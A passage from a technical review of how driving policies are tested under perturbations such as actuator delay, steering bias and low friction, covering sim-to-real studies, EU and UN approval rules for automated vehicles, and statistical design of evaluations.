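The paper's abstract gives the first drop as "from 100% to 25%", but the 100% comes from an easier test that allowed an error of 15 cm. In that test, success in Gazebo was 45%.

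The policy with the best score in PyBullet has the worst score in Gazebo. This reversal may be less dramatic than it looks, because each policy was probably tested in PyBullet with the same actuators it was trained with, so the 98% and the 78% would be scores on tasks of different difficulty. All the policies also come from a single random seed, and the SceneFactory-3D results on icy roads showed how much results can vary between seeds.

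These results are good evidence that a policy can depend on ideal actuators and that a more detailed simulator can reveal this before a hardware test. There is much less evidence from hardware. Zaim and colleagues report that policies validated in Gazebo transferred to the physical robot without further tuning, and they show one example drive, but they do not give the number of runs or a success rate. They also report no hardware test of the policy trained with ideal actuators, so its 25% in Gazebo is an untested prediction of how it would perform on the robot.

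### One car with two sets of tyres

Training on the vehicle itself avoids simulation error. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues did this with a one-tenth-scale race car in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025). Their policy adds small corrections to the steering and speed commands of MAP, a conventional controller that uses a table of tyre behaviour. The policy learned on the track during a single battery charge, which lasts 20 to 33 minutes.

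They repeated the experiment on the same track with more slippery tyres. The table gives mean lap times over 20 laps completed without leaving the track, and the learned policy's time is also averaged over three random seeds. The model predictive controller (MPC) is another conventional controller, included for comparison.

| Controller | Mean lap, μ ≈ 1.01 | Mean lap, μ ≈ 0.75 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
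| MPC | 11.95 s | 13.25 s | 11% |
| MAP | 10.50 s | 13.45 s | 28% |
| MAP with learned corrections | 9.56 s | 12.50 s | 31% |

Changing the tyres reversed the order of the two conventional controllers. MAP was 1.45 seconds faster than MPC on the grippy tyres but 0.2 seconds slower on the slippery ones. The second difference is small and may depend on tuning, but the reversal shows on a physical vehicle that a ranking from a high-grip test may not hold at lower grip.

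A simulator that changed only the friction coefficient would probably have underestimated how much time the two fastest controllers lost. If a car follows the same line and uses the same share of the available grip, its accelerations shrink in proportion to μ, and its lap time grows by a factor of √(1.01/0.75), or 16%. MAP and the learned policy lost almost twice as much. A single friction coefficient also does not capture how differently the two types of tyre behave in corners.

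Hildisch and colleagues retrained the policy from scratch for each set of tyres, so its times do not show how it would cope with an unexpected loss of grip. They also tested trained policies on a second track with the same tyres. One of the three seeds beat MAP there after a single collision. The other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the test. The policies had trained only on the real car, without a simulator, and this by itself did not prepare them for new conditions.

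### What a real Corolla does with a command

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose AI models on driving a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. The models probably had no training specific to driving. They received camera images and chose a steering level, a speed and a duration, which a modified version of openpilot carried out. One of 11 attempts reached the finish. Eight ended at the first corner, largely because the models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on.

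DrivingBench has no simulated version, so these attempts cannot show whether simulation would have predicted the outcome. But the researchers also measured how the car carried out its commands, always at less than 3 m/s:

| Command | Response of the car |
|---|---|
| Change the steering while rolling | 90% of the change after a median of 1.9 s |
| Change the steering from rest | 90% of the change after a median of 4.0 s |
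| Turn the steering wheel by 180° (full steering) | A median of 129° |
| Drive at 0.8 to 1.5 m/s from rest | 1.6 to 2.4 m/s |

Steering takes longer from rest because openpilot does not steer until the car reaches 0.3 m/s. The excess speed comes from an integral term. While the car stands still, the software keeps raising its acceleration command because the car isn't accelerating. When the command is strong enough to move the car, the accumulated excess carries it past the requested speed.

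Both effects depend on whether the car is already moving, so random noise or a constant bias would not reproduce them. If a simulator used a single steering delay fitted while the car was rolling, its steering would respond about two seconds too early when the car was at rest. This matters for a policy that often has to turn after stopping, for instance at a junction.

The researchers had the same problem with their own instructions to the models. They wrote, based on a calibration run from rest, that a 90° turn at 1 m/s with full steering takes about 60 seconds. At the turning radius measured in the actual attempts, about 16 metres, it would take about 25 seconds. The calibration run used the same car but a different speed and command length. These figures are for a Corolla with an aftermarket control system at very low speed, and a car built for automated driving may respond much faster.

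### Fitting a simulator to a vehicle

To fit a simulator to a vehicle, engineers start with what they can measure directly, such as its mass and wheelbase. They then give the real vehicle simple commands, such as a sudden change in steering angle, and record the response. Finally, they adjust the unknown parameters until the simulated vehicle responds in the same way. A common model of a steering actuator combines a gain G, a dead time d and a gradual response with time constant τ:

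```
δ(t) = G·u·(1 − e^(−(t − d)/τ))   for t > d
time to reach 90% = d + 2.3·τ
```

Here u is the commanded angle and δ(t) is the actual angle at time t after the command. One summary figure is not enough to fit this model. Both of the following actuators reach 90% after 1.9 seconds, like the rolling Corolla:

| Dead time d | Time constant τ | Phase lost at 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.74 s | 48° |
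| 1.0 s | 0.39 s | 79° |

A steering loop with a crossover at 1 rad/s and a phase margin of 60°, excluding the actuator's response, is stable with the short dead time and unstable with the long one. Engineers therefore need to fit the whole response curve at several speeds and command sizes.

Wiberg and colleagues adjusted about 50 parameters by hand, including 14 for the steering and 24 for the suspension arms. They kept the same control settings for the front and rear arms, although the real machine extended its rear arms faster. Using more parameters would have improved the match to the calibration tests, perhaps by fitting peculiarities of those tests that would not recur.

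Because of such overfitting, engineers check a simulator on drives that were not used to fit it. They feed the recorded commands into the simulator and compare the simulated motion with the measured motion. Wiberg and colleagues did this with a 25-metre drive in which an early learned controller switched its commands erratically. The simulated arms moved much like the real ones.

But policy A, which also switched its commands rapidly, worked only in simulation. The published comparison from the held-out drive covers the arms' movement and load, whereas policy A's commands strained the hydraulic motors. A held-out drive therefore validates a simulator only for the quantities compared.

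Replaying recorded commands also leaves out feedback, so a further test is needed in which the policy drives both the simulated and the real vehicle. Wiberg and colleagues used policy C1 to drive through the same series of targets in simulation and on the real machine. The two paths mostly overlapped, but the real machine drifted away from the simulated path at the first left turn. The next targets were then harder to reach, and it missed some of them, although it eventually completed the route.

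The errors that remain on held-out drives can help set how severe the perturbations should be. If the simulated steering is usually within 0.5° of the measured angle but sometimes 2° off, the measurements support testing with errors of up to 2°. One calibration is not enough, because a vehicle's behaviour changes. Maghsoumi and Fallah point out that a race car's behaviour varies with speed, temperature and the track surface. Repeating the calibration with different loads, tyres and weather would give a range for each parameter.

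### A perturbation sweep without a measured car

In *CAPE*, by contrast, Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026) never compared their results with a physical vehicle. They trained three vehicle models on data from a simulator of a 1:43-scale race car, combined each model with each of five conventional controllers, and tested all 15 combinations on a track that was not in the training data.

As the severity of their test rises from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, measurement noise grows from 0% to 5% and random disturbances of the car's motion from 0% to 10%. At every level above zero, the steering also responds 20 milliseconds late, the motion sensors drift, a crosswind blows, the car is 5% heavier and its tyres have 10% less grip. The sweep can show the severity at which a controller starts to fail, but it cannot show whether the delay, the wind or one of the changes to the car causes the failure, because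 these all begin together and then stay the same.

Another weakness of the noise model is that each measurement's error is proportional to its value, even for the car's coordinates. At 1% noise, the position error is typically 1 cm when a coordinate is 1 metre and almost zero near the map's origin. The difficulty of a bend therefore depends on where the origin happens to be.

With a controller that adapts its predictions during the drive, the average lap time is 5.82 seconds for the group's own vehicle model and 8.80 and 12.99 seconds for the other two, counting each failed run as 15 seconds. In the main comparison, each model serves as both the simulated car and the controller's prediction of it, so these averages do not show which model is most realistic. A model that made driving too easy could also produce fast laps.

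The test on the unseen track also does not show whether the simulated cars are realistic, because Ali and colleagues use the track's racing line only as a path to follow, not as a record of how a car moved. The sweep tests how well the controllers work with the simulated cars on a new track. Testing the models' realism would require recorded drives of a physical car on that track.

### The same policy in a simulator and in a full-size car

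In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) trained steering policies to follow and overtake another car, using a simulator that generates new camera views from recordings of real roads. They then tested the policies in a full-size Lexus RX 450H. In both the simulator and the car, they measured interventions, the smallest gap to the other car and how far the ego vehicle strayed from its lane.

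Even with matching measurements, the results are not fully comparable. In the simulator, an intervention means the two cars overlap, whereas in the Lexus it means the safety driver has taken over. A careful safety driver takes over before contact, so the same driving could produce more interventions on the road. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting how often the gap between the cars falls below a fixed distance in both settings.

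The Lexus also drove at only about 15 km/h, and the simulator used a kinematic vehicle model. At this speed, the sideways acceleration in a bend with a 30-metre radius is 0.6 m/s², well within the range where such a model is accurate. The experiment can therefore test whether a policy trained on generated images works with a real camera, but not whether the simulator predicts a skid.

A stronger study would run perhaps ten policies with different strengths many times each, in a calibrated simulator and on a test track, and report the correlation between the simulator and track scores. It would repeat this with a measured steering offset, an added delay and a wet surface. If the correlation were higher with the perturbed simulator than with the unperturbed one, there would be some reason to trust perturbed tests for ranking policies. The forestry experiment comes closest to this among the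 physical tests described here, but it has only four policies and at most three flat-ground runs for each.

### From small or slow vehicles to road cars

Small cars are cheap to crash, but a delay affects them differently. If a small car and a full-size one have the same grip, they can reach the same accelerations. On a course scaled down by a factor of s, the same manoeuvre then takes 1/√s of the time:

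```
equivalent full-size speed = √s × speed of the small car
equivalent full-size delay = √s × delay of the small car
```

A one-tenth-scale car at 6.5 m/s corresponds to a full-size car at about 21 m/s, and a delay of 0.1 seconds affects it as much as 0.32 seconds would affect the full-size car. The 20-millisecond delay on CAPE's 1:43-scale car corresponds to 0.13 seconds on a full-size car. A latency limit copied directly from a small car would therefore be too strict for a road car. Position errors scale with length, so a 2 cm error on a one-tenth-scale car corresponds to 20 cm on a road car.

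This conversion does not account for components that work differently. A small electric steering motor, a road car's power steering and the Xt28's hydraulics all behave differently, and small tyres produce a different force for a given slip. A failure on a small car can therefore suggest what to test on a road car, but the severity of perturbation that causes the failure has to be measured on the road car.

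Slow tests on full-size vehicles have the right steering, brakes and computers, but they barely test the limits of the tyres' grip. At 3 m/s on its 16-metre turning radius, the Corolla needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s², which even a road with μ = 0.18 can supply. The van in Huang and colleagues' delay experiment drove at up to 4 m/s, so its tolerance of old images may not extend to normal traffic speeds. A slow test isn't always easier, because the Corolla's steering delay from rest and its sudden launch occur only when it starts from a standstill. A test that begins with the car already moving would miss both.

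## What safety standards and approval rules ask of simulated tests

Before a manufacturer can sell a fully automated vehicle in the EU, an authority has to approve the vehicle type. The authority assesses the whole automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving, so it does not approve a learned policy separately. Simulation can supply part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is accurate enough for that purpose.

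### Which rules apply in late 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force since September 2022, covers automated valet parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, added provisions for valet parking and lifted the limit on how many vehicles with this function a manufacturer can have approved.

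In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two sets of global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals, while the global technical regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

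The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. For the template, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

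According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the two UN drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

### Where friction, faults and sensor errors belong

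The 2022 text of the EU regulation sorts test scenarios into three classes. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable situations in normal driving. Critical scenarios involve rare or difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun that blinds a camera. In failure scenarios, part of the car or the driving system breaks down.

Under the regulation, a jammed steering motor or a dead camera counts as a failure scenario. Fog, glare and slippery roads are environmental conditions, as are crosswinds, though the regulation does not name them. If a detector misses a pedestrian while working as designed, the regulation treats this as a design insufficiency, not a fault. Because the class depends on the cause, different requirements can apply to errors that give the policy identical inputs. For example, a camera image may be black because a cable broke or because the car entered an unlit tunnel.

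Small, lasting errors fit these classes poorly. If a manufacturer's specification allows the steering to be up to 1° off, a car with a 1° offset has no fault. Yet even in perfect weather, it would soon leave its lane if nothing corrected the offset. The manufacturer's general duty to rule out unreasonable risk covers this error, but none of the tests listed in the regulation includes it.

The regulation treats cameras that have shifted out of position similarly. Manufacturers must state the installation tolerances that affect performance, such as mounting angles, and have a process for managing sensor wear, but they do not have to run a driving test with a camera at the edge of its tolerance.

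The road friction used in testing depends on the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer declares that the system can drive. The test site has to match this domain, and the regulation gives friction as an example. A manufacturer that excludes snow therefore does not have to test on snow, but its system must detect when it reaches the limits of its domain and then stop safely.

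The regulation lists conditions the system has to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings. The list, which is not exhaustive, leaves out friction, which is harder to detect than most of the listed conditions.

### A braking rule that assumes good grip

The regulation's most precise requirement concerns vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that cut in front of the car. The automated vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is at least

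```
TTC = v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2
```

Here v_rel is the speed difference between the two road users. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, the regulation assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² (β), 0.1 seconds to start braking (ρ), and a further 0.3 seconds to reach full braking (τ).

These values contain assumptions about friction and delay. Braking at 6 m/s² requires a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.61, which many wet roads don't provide. A reaction time of 0.1 seconds is also short for a learned policy. The fastest policy on Huang and colleagues' van had an end-to-end latency of about 0.7 seconds. The table compares the regulation's threshold with the time to collision a car would need if all it could do was brake after the cut-in.

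| Speed difference | Threshold in the regulation | Needed at μ = 0.5 | Needed at μ = 0.18 | Needed with good grip and ρ = 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 0.82 s | 1.82 s | 1.31 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 1.95 s | 4.97 s | 2.24 s |

The requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions", so it also covers wet roads. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, a car with the assumed reaction time cannot meet it by braking alone at any speed difference. The car would have to steer away or react before the other vehicle is in its lane. It may have time to do so, because the duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

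Manufacturers can also use values other than the formula's if they document their own assumptions, show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and support this with data from vehicles in service.

### Who sets the severity and the pass level

Most of the other deviations have no number attached. The table summarises the 2022 text.

| Deviation | Requirement | Severity | Pass level |
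|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision | Set by the formula | No collision |
| Pedestrian crosses in plain view | Avoid a collision at up to 60 km/h | Walking speed up to 5 km/h | No collision |
| Harmless object in the lane | Avoid emergency braking | Examples are a manhole lid and a small branch | No braking demand above 5 m/s² |
| Fault in any single unit | Simulate the fault and check the reaction | Not stated | Consistent with the manufacturer's hazard analysis and the general requirements |
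| Faulty sensor data | Show "adequate robustness" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Low friction | Match the test site to the declared domain | Depends on the domain | General safety requirements |
| Heavy load | Test at any permissible load and document that the system works at all loads | Vehicle's load limits | General safety requirements |
| Small steering offset or late actuator | No separate test | Not stated | Not stated |

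The numerical limits mostly concern what other road users do. For errors in the car and its sensors, the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on how severe the tested errors must be and what counts as a pass. The authority has some power over this because it chooses the combinations of test parameters and can request additional scenarios within the declared domain.

This flexibility is useful because a single friction level would not suit both a valet-parking system in a dry garage and a shuttle on a mountain road. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to tune their systems to fixed tests, as participants did on the CARLA leaderboard. But two manufacturers can test at different severities and both gain approval, so approval does not show which vehicle tolerates larger errors.

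### How a credibility assessment works

The 2022 text suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving around the clock. The time required is a strong argument for simulation, but the regulation does not allow approval on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness physical tests, including lane keeping, collision avoidance and parking where relevant to the vehicle.

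Manufacturers that use simulation as evidence have to show that it is credible. They first state the simulator's scope, meaning what it is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 15 m/s on a wet road, with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 and a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, and stops in 25.9 metres. The stated scope might include straight-line braking on wet asphalt but exclude skids in bends.

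The manufacturer then documents the data behind the model, including noise, bias and gaps in coverage, and explains how it calibrated the parameters. Friction measurements from dry days, for example, would be poor evidence that the simulated wet road is accurate. The manufacturer also has to show that the people who validate and use the simulator are properly trained.

Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Engineers test the code, estimate rounding and time-step errors, and search for inputs that make the model behave unrealistically. These checks should catch mistakes like the confusion of degrees and radians in Bench2Drive's comfort score.

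Verification also includes a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary the model's parameters to find out which matter most. In the braking example, 10% less friction lengthens the stop to 28.5 metres, while a 10% longer delay lengthens it only to 26.2 metres, so friction needs more careful calibration. The regulation requires these runs in order to assess the simulator. They resemble a perturbation test of the policy, but the regulation sets no level of performance that the driving system has to retain.

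Validation compares the simulator with physical measurements. Manufacturers can validate the simulated steering, brakes and sensors separately or test the complete simulation, using measures such as position, speed, detection rate or the moment braking begins. They set the required level of agreement and must justify it. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated set. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. For example, Wiberg and colleagues' forestry simulator did well on a held-out drive but missed the strain on the hydraulics.

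In the last step, the manufacturer estimates how uncertain the results are. If measurements place μ between 0.45 and 0.55 and the delay between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, the real car could take between 22.4 and 30.0 metres to stop. A car that stops 3 metres short of an obstacle in simulation could therefore hit it in reality, because the real car may need 4.1 metres more. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect this uncertainty.

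It also asks manufacturers to separate uncertainty they can reduce from uncertainty they can only estimate. For example, better measurements can narrow the range for an actuator's delay, but a road's grip will still change with the weather. The manufacturer records all of this in a simulation handbook for the authority and must be able to trace each result to the simulator version that produced it.

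The UN texts contain the same idea. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft template requires evidence of credibility for track and road tests as well as simulation. Physical tests can also mislead, for instance if they are run at too low a speed. A proposal of 10 June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

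Driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise, are subject to a similar procedure under UN Regulation No. 171, published on EUR-Lex, which has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. Work on the rules for automated driving continues. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission paper of 2 October 2026 that identifies testing topics the first versions of those rules did not address.

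### Perfect perception in a consumer rating

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* states that "perfect perception can be assumed" in the simulation models. The virtual sensors need the same positions, viewing angles and range as the real ones, but the model does not have to include perception errors. Manufacturers may also simplify the vehicle dynamics if the model keeps the characteristics that matter in the tested scenarios.

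These assumptions resemble nuPlan's. A virtual test under them can show whether a car brakes at the right moment once it has correctly located a pedestrian. It cannot show how the car would respond to a late detection or a misaligned camera unless the manufacturer chooses to add these errors.

### Approval evidence and leaderboard scores

A leaderboard ranks many policies on the same routes, so it needs fixed conditions and a common score. An approval authority has to decide whether one type of vehicle is safe enough within its declared domain. A score averaged over routes is not enough to decide this, because a policy that scores 90 might still fail whenever the road is wet and a pedestrian is crossing.

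Researchers can rerun an open benchmark and find its faults, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did with Bench2Drive, but outsiders cannot check approval evidence this way. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis confidential, though the authority can inspect it. The public therefore cannot learn from an approval how a vehicle's performance changes as its steering, brakes or sensors get worse.

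Approval rules require the manufacturer to report each year on how its vehicles perform in service and to show that this is consistent with the safety assessment made before launch. If the assessment relied on simulation, the report also tests whether the simulation predicted behaviour on the road, a check that simulator benchmarks lack. The reports go to the authorities and the Commission, and the regulation does not require manufacturers to publish them.

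## Designing an evaluation that includes these deviations

Leaderboards mostly test the nominal condition, and approval rules leave the manufacturer and the authority to set most severity levels. A research group that wants to know how a policy copes with late steering or a wet road therefore has to decide for itself which errors to simulate, how large to make them and what counts as a pass. For example, a group testing a policy for a fleet of delivery vans could follow the steps below in order.

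### State the operating conditions

The group starts by specifying that the vans will drive on city streets at up to 50 km/h, with any permitted load, in rain but not on snow or ice. It also defines a failure, for instance a collision or leaving the road, and sets a maximum failure rate of 5% on its test routes. The limit is this high because the routes are much harder than ordinary trips.

Without this step, the group can't tell whether a failure at a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.18 matters. It doesn't matter for these vans, because they stay in the depot when it snows. The group should also settle on the test conditions before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to drop the ones in which its policy fails.

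### Measure the errors before simulating them

Canevaro and colleagues did not base the noise levels they added in nuPlan on measurements of a real steering system, so a planner's score at the high noise level cannot be used to predict how it would drive in a particular car. The van group can avoid this problem by measuring its own vehicles. The table lists eight perturbations the group might choose.

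| Perturbation | Measurement that sets the range | Where the error enters the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering bias | Wheel angle at a zero command, on many vans | Between tracking controller and steering |
| Wrong steering gain | Response to steering commands of several sizes | Between tracking controller and steering |
| Actuator dead time | Response to sudden commands, from rest and while rolling | Between tracking controller and actuators |
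| Late plans | Time from camera exposure to finished plan | Between policy and tracking controller |
| Heavy load | Weight of empty and full vans | Mass, inertia and centre of gravity |
| Low friction | Braking tests on wet streets | Tyre model |
| Position bias | Comparison with a surveyed position | State estimate |
| Dirty camera lens | Images from vans in service | Camera image, before any processing |

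A reasonable start is to test each perturbation at a typical value, a rare value and a value beyond anything measured. If the steering bias of 40 vans has a median of 0.3° and a 95th percentile of 0.8°, the tests could use 0.3°, 0.8° and 1.6°. Testing the largest value shows how much margin the policy has, which tests within the measured range may not reveal.

### Fix where each error enters

The effect of an error can depend on where it enters the control loop. In CARLA, the car's steering can move away from centre by at most 12.5% of full lock per 0.05-second simulation step. If a tester adds random errors of 20% of full lock before this rate limit, only part of each error reaches the wheels, whereas errors added after the limit reach them in full. Two groups could therefore report the same noise level but run tests of very different difficulty.

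A position bias should be applied to the inputs of both the policy and the tracking controller, because in most vehicles they use the same position estimate. The scoring code should use the true position; otherwise, it will count a van that drives 20 cm off centre as centred.

### Record the harness

Every result should come with the vehicle model, the tracking controller and its settings, the simulator version, the decision rate and the rule for what the car does while it waits for a command. Maghsoumi and Fallah also ask that the computer hardware and the 95th or 99th percentile of latency be reported.

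The nominal condition can contain errors of its own. In CARLA, Wang and colleagues, who developed DIVA, found that about 7% of command changes took effect one step late. They suspect that the program sending the commands was not fully synchronised with the simulator. A one-step delay added in such a test is therefore added to a baseline that already has some delay.

Scoring rules can determine whether a cautious policy scores well or badly. In their comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, Wang and colleagues describe two protocols for the same routes. The first multiplies the driving score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, while the second reports slow driving separately. A policy that slows down for a wet road, finishes without a collision and incurs two of these penalties would score 49 under the first protocol and 100 under the second. For a friction test, the group should use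 the second protocol and report speed alongside the score.

If evaluators don't record the tracking controller, they may attribute its effects to the policy, as happened with Bench2Drive's steering override. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend checking for this fault and for a misplaced route target in future closed-loop evaluations.

### Run matched pairs

A perturbed run and its nominal counterpart should have the same route, starting state, traffic and weather. The effect of the perturbation is then the paired score difference D:

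```
D = (1/n) · Σ [ S_i(perturbed) − S_i(nominal) ]
95% interval ≈ D ± 1.96 · s_d / √n
```

S_i is the score on route i, n is the number of routes and s_d is the standard deviation of the n differences.

Testing the same routes in both conditions gives a more precise estimate of the difference in scores, because a hard route tends to lower both. Suppose scores vary between routes with a standard deviation of 30 points in each condition, and the scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8. With 220 routes per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is about ±2.5 points for paired runs and ±5.6 points for unpaired runs. Unpaired runs would need five times as many routes for the same precision.

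Two runs with the same random seed can still have different traffic. If the steering noise and the traffic take their random numbers from one generator, switching on the noise changes which cars appear later. Separate generators for the traffic, the policy and the perturbation prevent this. Zhu and colleagues also check their paired runs automatically. Their software records the route, initial state, road and controller of every run, and it rejects a comparison if the two runs differ in anything except the intended change.

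The test routes must stay the same when the group retrains its policy. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising driving styles, one random seed initially controlled both the training and the choice of test drives, so retraining with a new seed also changed the test drives. One model appeared to improve the log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts the data, by 1.16 nats, but its gain was 0.07 nats when the test drives were fixed.

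A claim about a training method requires testing several independently trained policies. *MOVER* (2026) uses three training seeds in Bench2Drive, tests each on all 220 routes, and keeps simulator conditions the same for the methods it compares. Testing on more routes cannot make up for too few training seeds. Zhu and colleagues tested each policy on 1,024 copies of their traffic scene, but they used only four seeds. The 95% interval for the effect of icy roads on policies with a friction preview still ran from a loss of 59 percentage points to a gain of 6.

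### Work out how many routes are enough

A published interval gives a rough idea of the number of routes a test needs. In the 52-route comparison between DIVA and the PID controller, the interval was about ±7.3 points. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of routes, so an interval of ±3 points would require

```
n = 52 × (7.3 / 3)² ≈ 308 routes
```

Bench2Drive has only 220 routes. The estimate may be too high for the full set because the 52 routes were unusually difficult. On the other 168, DIVA scored 92.1 and the PID controller scored 91.2, so there was less room for large differences.

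Repeating every route three times does not triple the number of routes. The repeats average out chance variation between runs, but not the variation between routes:

```
s_d² = s_route² + s_run² / k
```

Here k is the number of runs per route and condition, s_route is how much the perturbation's true effect varies between routes, and s_run is how much a single difference varies between runs. If s_route is 20 points and s_run is 15, running each route three times under each condition instead of once reduces s_d only from 25 to about 22.

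Comparing collision rates takes larger samples than comparing average scores. *MOVER* reports 18 collisions for one version of its planner and 29 for another, among 15,357 open-loop checks. The first count is more than a third lower, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, even if every check were independent.

Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. With 24 independent comparisons at the 95% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is 71%. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, use the Holm correction to limit this risk. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

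An interval for the difference between two policies' scores that contains zero does not establish that the policies are equally good. *FAST* (2026), which presents a way to train driving policies in parallel, calls such a result statistical equivalence. By that rule, a smaller test makes equivalence easier to claim because its interval is wider. When Wang and colleagues trained DIVA through a kinematic model, for example, its score changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +6.6. That interval is compatible with no loss and with a loss of 8 points. To claim equivalence, evaluators should set a margin in advance, such as ±3 points, and require the whole interval to lie within it.

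### Sweep the severity

One perturbed condition shows whether a policy copes with that condition, but not how close it is to failing. The group therefore measures the failure rate F at each severity s and looks for the lowest severity at which it exceeds the limit:

```
s* = smallest s for which F(s) > F_max
```

If the policy fails on 2% of routes with a steering bias of 0.8° and on 12% with 1.6°, and F_max is 5%, then s* probably lies between the two biases. The group can test 1.2° next and keep halving the gap. Two of the delays tested in the SWIFT experiment were 400 ms apart, and three more tests would have narrowed that gap to 50 ms.

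Testing a few severities beyond s* is worthwhile, because a policy may fail at one severity and pass at a harsher one, as Pure Pursuit did in DynLimit.

The measured failure rate is uncertain too. Even 220 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is below the group's limit of 5%, at most five of the 220 runs can fail. With eight failures, the measured rate would be 3.6%, but the true rate could still be above 5%.

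### Do not rank policies by retention alone

Retention is the simplest summary of a perturbation's effect:

```
R(s) = mean score at severity s / mean nominal score
```

The group should calculate retention by dividing the mean score under the deviations by the mean nominal score, instead of averaging the ratios for individual routes, because a route with a nominal score of zero has no ratio. Retention can still make a weak policy look robust, because a car that never moves scores the same on every surface.

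Zhu and colleagues' results include a less extreme example. On the dry road, the controller IDM-17 gets 68% of vehicles through the closure and PDM-Closed-17 gets all of them. At μ = 0.35, the figures are 67% and 94%. IDM-17 retains more of its dry-road success rate, about 98% against 94%, although many more of its vehicles fail.

The same thing happens when one planner is tested in two places. In the standard nuPlan scenes, the strongest jitter lowers Diffusion Planner's score from 90 to 63, a retention of 71%. In the new cities, where the planner already fails often, it lowers the score from 37 to 33, a retention of 88%. Because retention can be higher where the planner drives worse, it is useful only when reported with both scores.

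An average score over perturbations can hide a very low score under one of them. A policy that scores 95 under seven perturbations and 15 under the eighth has the same average, 85, as one that scores 85 under all eight. If the eighth perturbation is rain, the first policy is unfit for vehicles that must drive in rain.

An average over test conditions can hide a poor result in one of them. Mallak and Maalouf varied the surroundings, season, weather, time of day and other road users in VISTA, a simulator that creates new camera views from recorded drives. One of their policies, trained on recordings of a rural road on dry summer days, had an average success rate of 88.5% across 15 changed conditions, but only 60.6% in a city with everything else unchanged. Averages over routes can also hide poor results, so the group should also report the mean score on the worst tenth of routes and the number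 of runs with a collision.

### Combine perturbations that occur together

Rain makes the road slippery and the camera image worse at the same time, and a heavily loaded van may also have late brakes. Tests of one perturbation at a time can miss failures that only a combination causes. The interaction I measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

```
I = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)
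```

A negative interaction value means that two deviations together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In Zhu and colleagues' simulator, a 4.5% descent lengthens the stopping distance from 16 m/s by 0.8 metres on a dry road but by 22 metres on ice (μ = 0.18). The descent reduces deceleration by almost the same amount on both surfaces, but this matters far more on ice, where the car can decelerate only slowly. Even so, the share of vehicles that got through the closure showed no clear interaction between slope and friction, so an interaction in the physics does not always appear in the score.

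Combinations can also be easier than expected. Mallak and Maalouf's rural policy succeeded in 92.1% of runs at night and 60.6% in the city by day. Adding up the separate losses would predict about 53% in the city at night, but the policy succeeded in 84.8% of those runs. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes the edges of the road easier to see. Each run lasts less than seven seconds, so the figures may not hold for longer drives.

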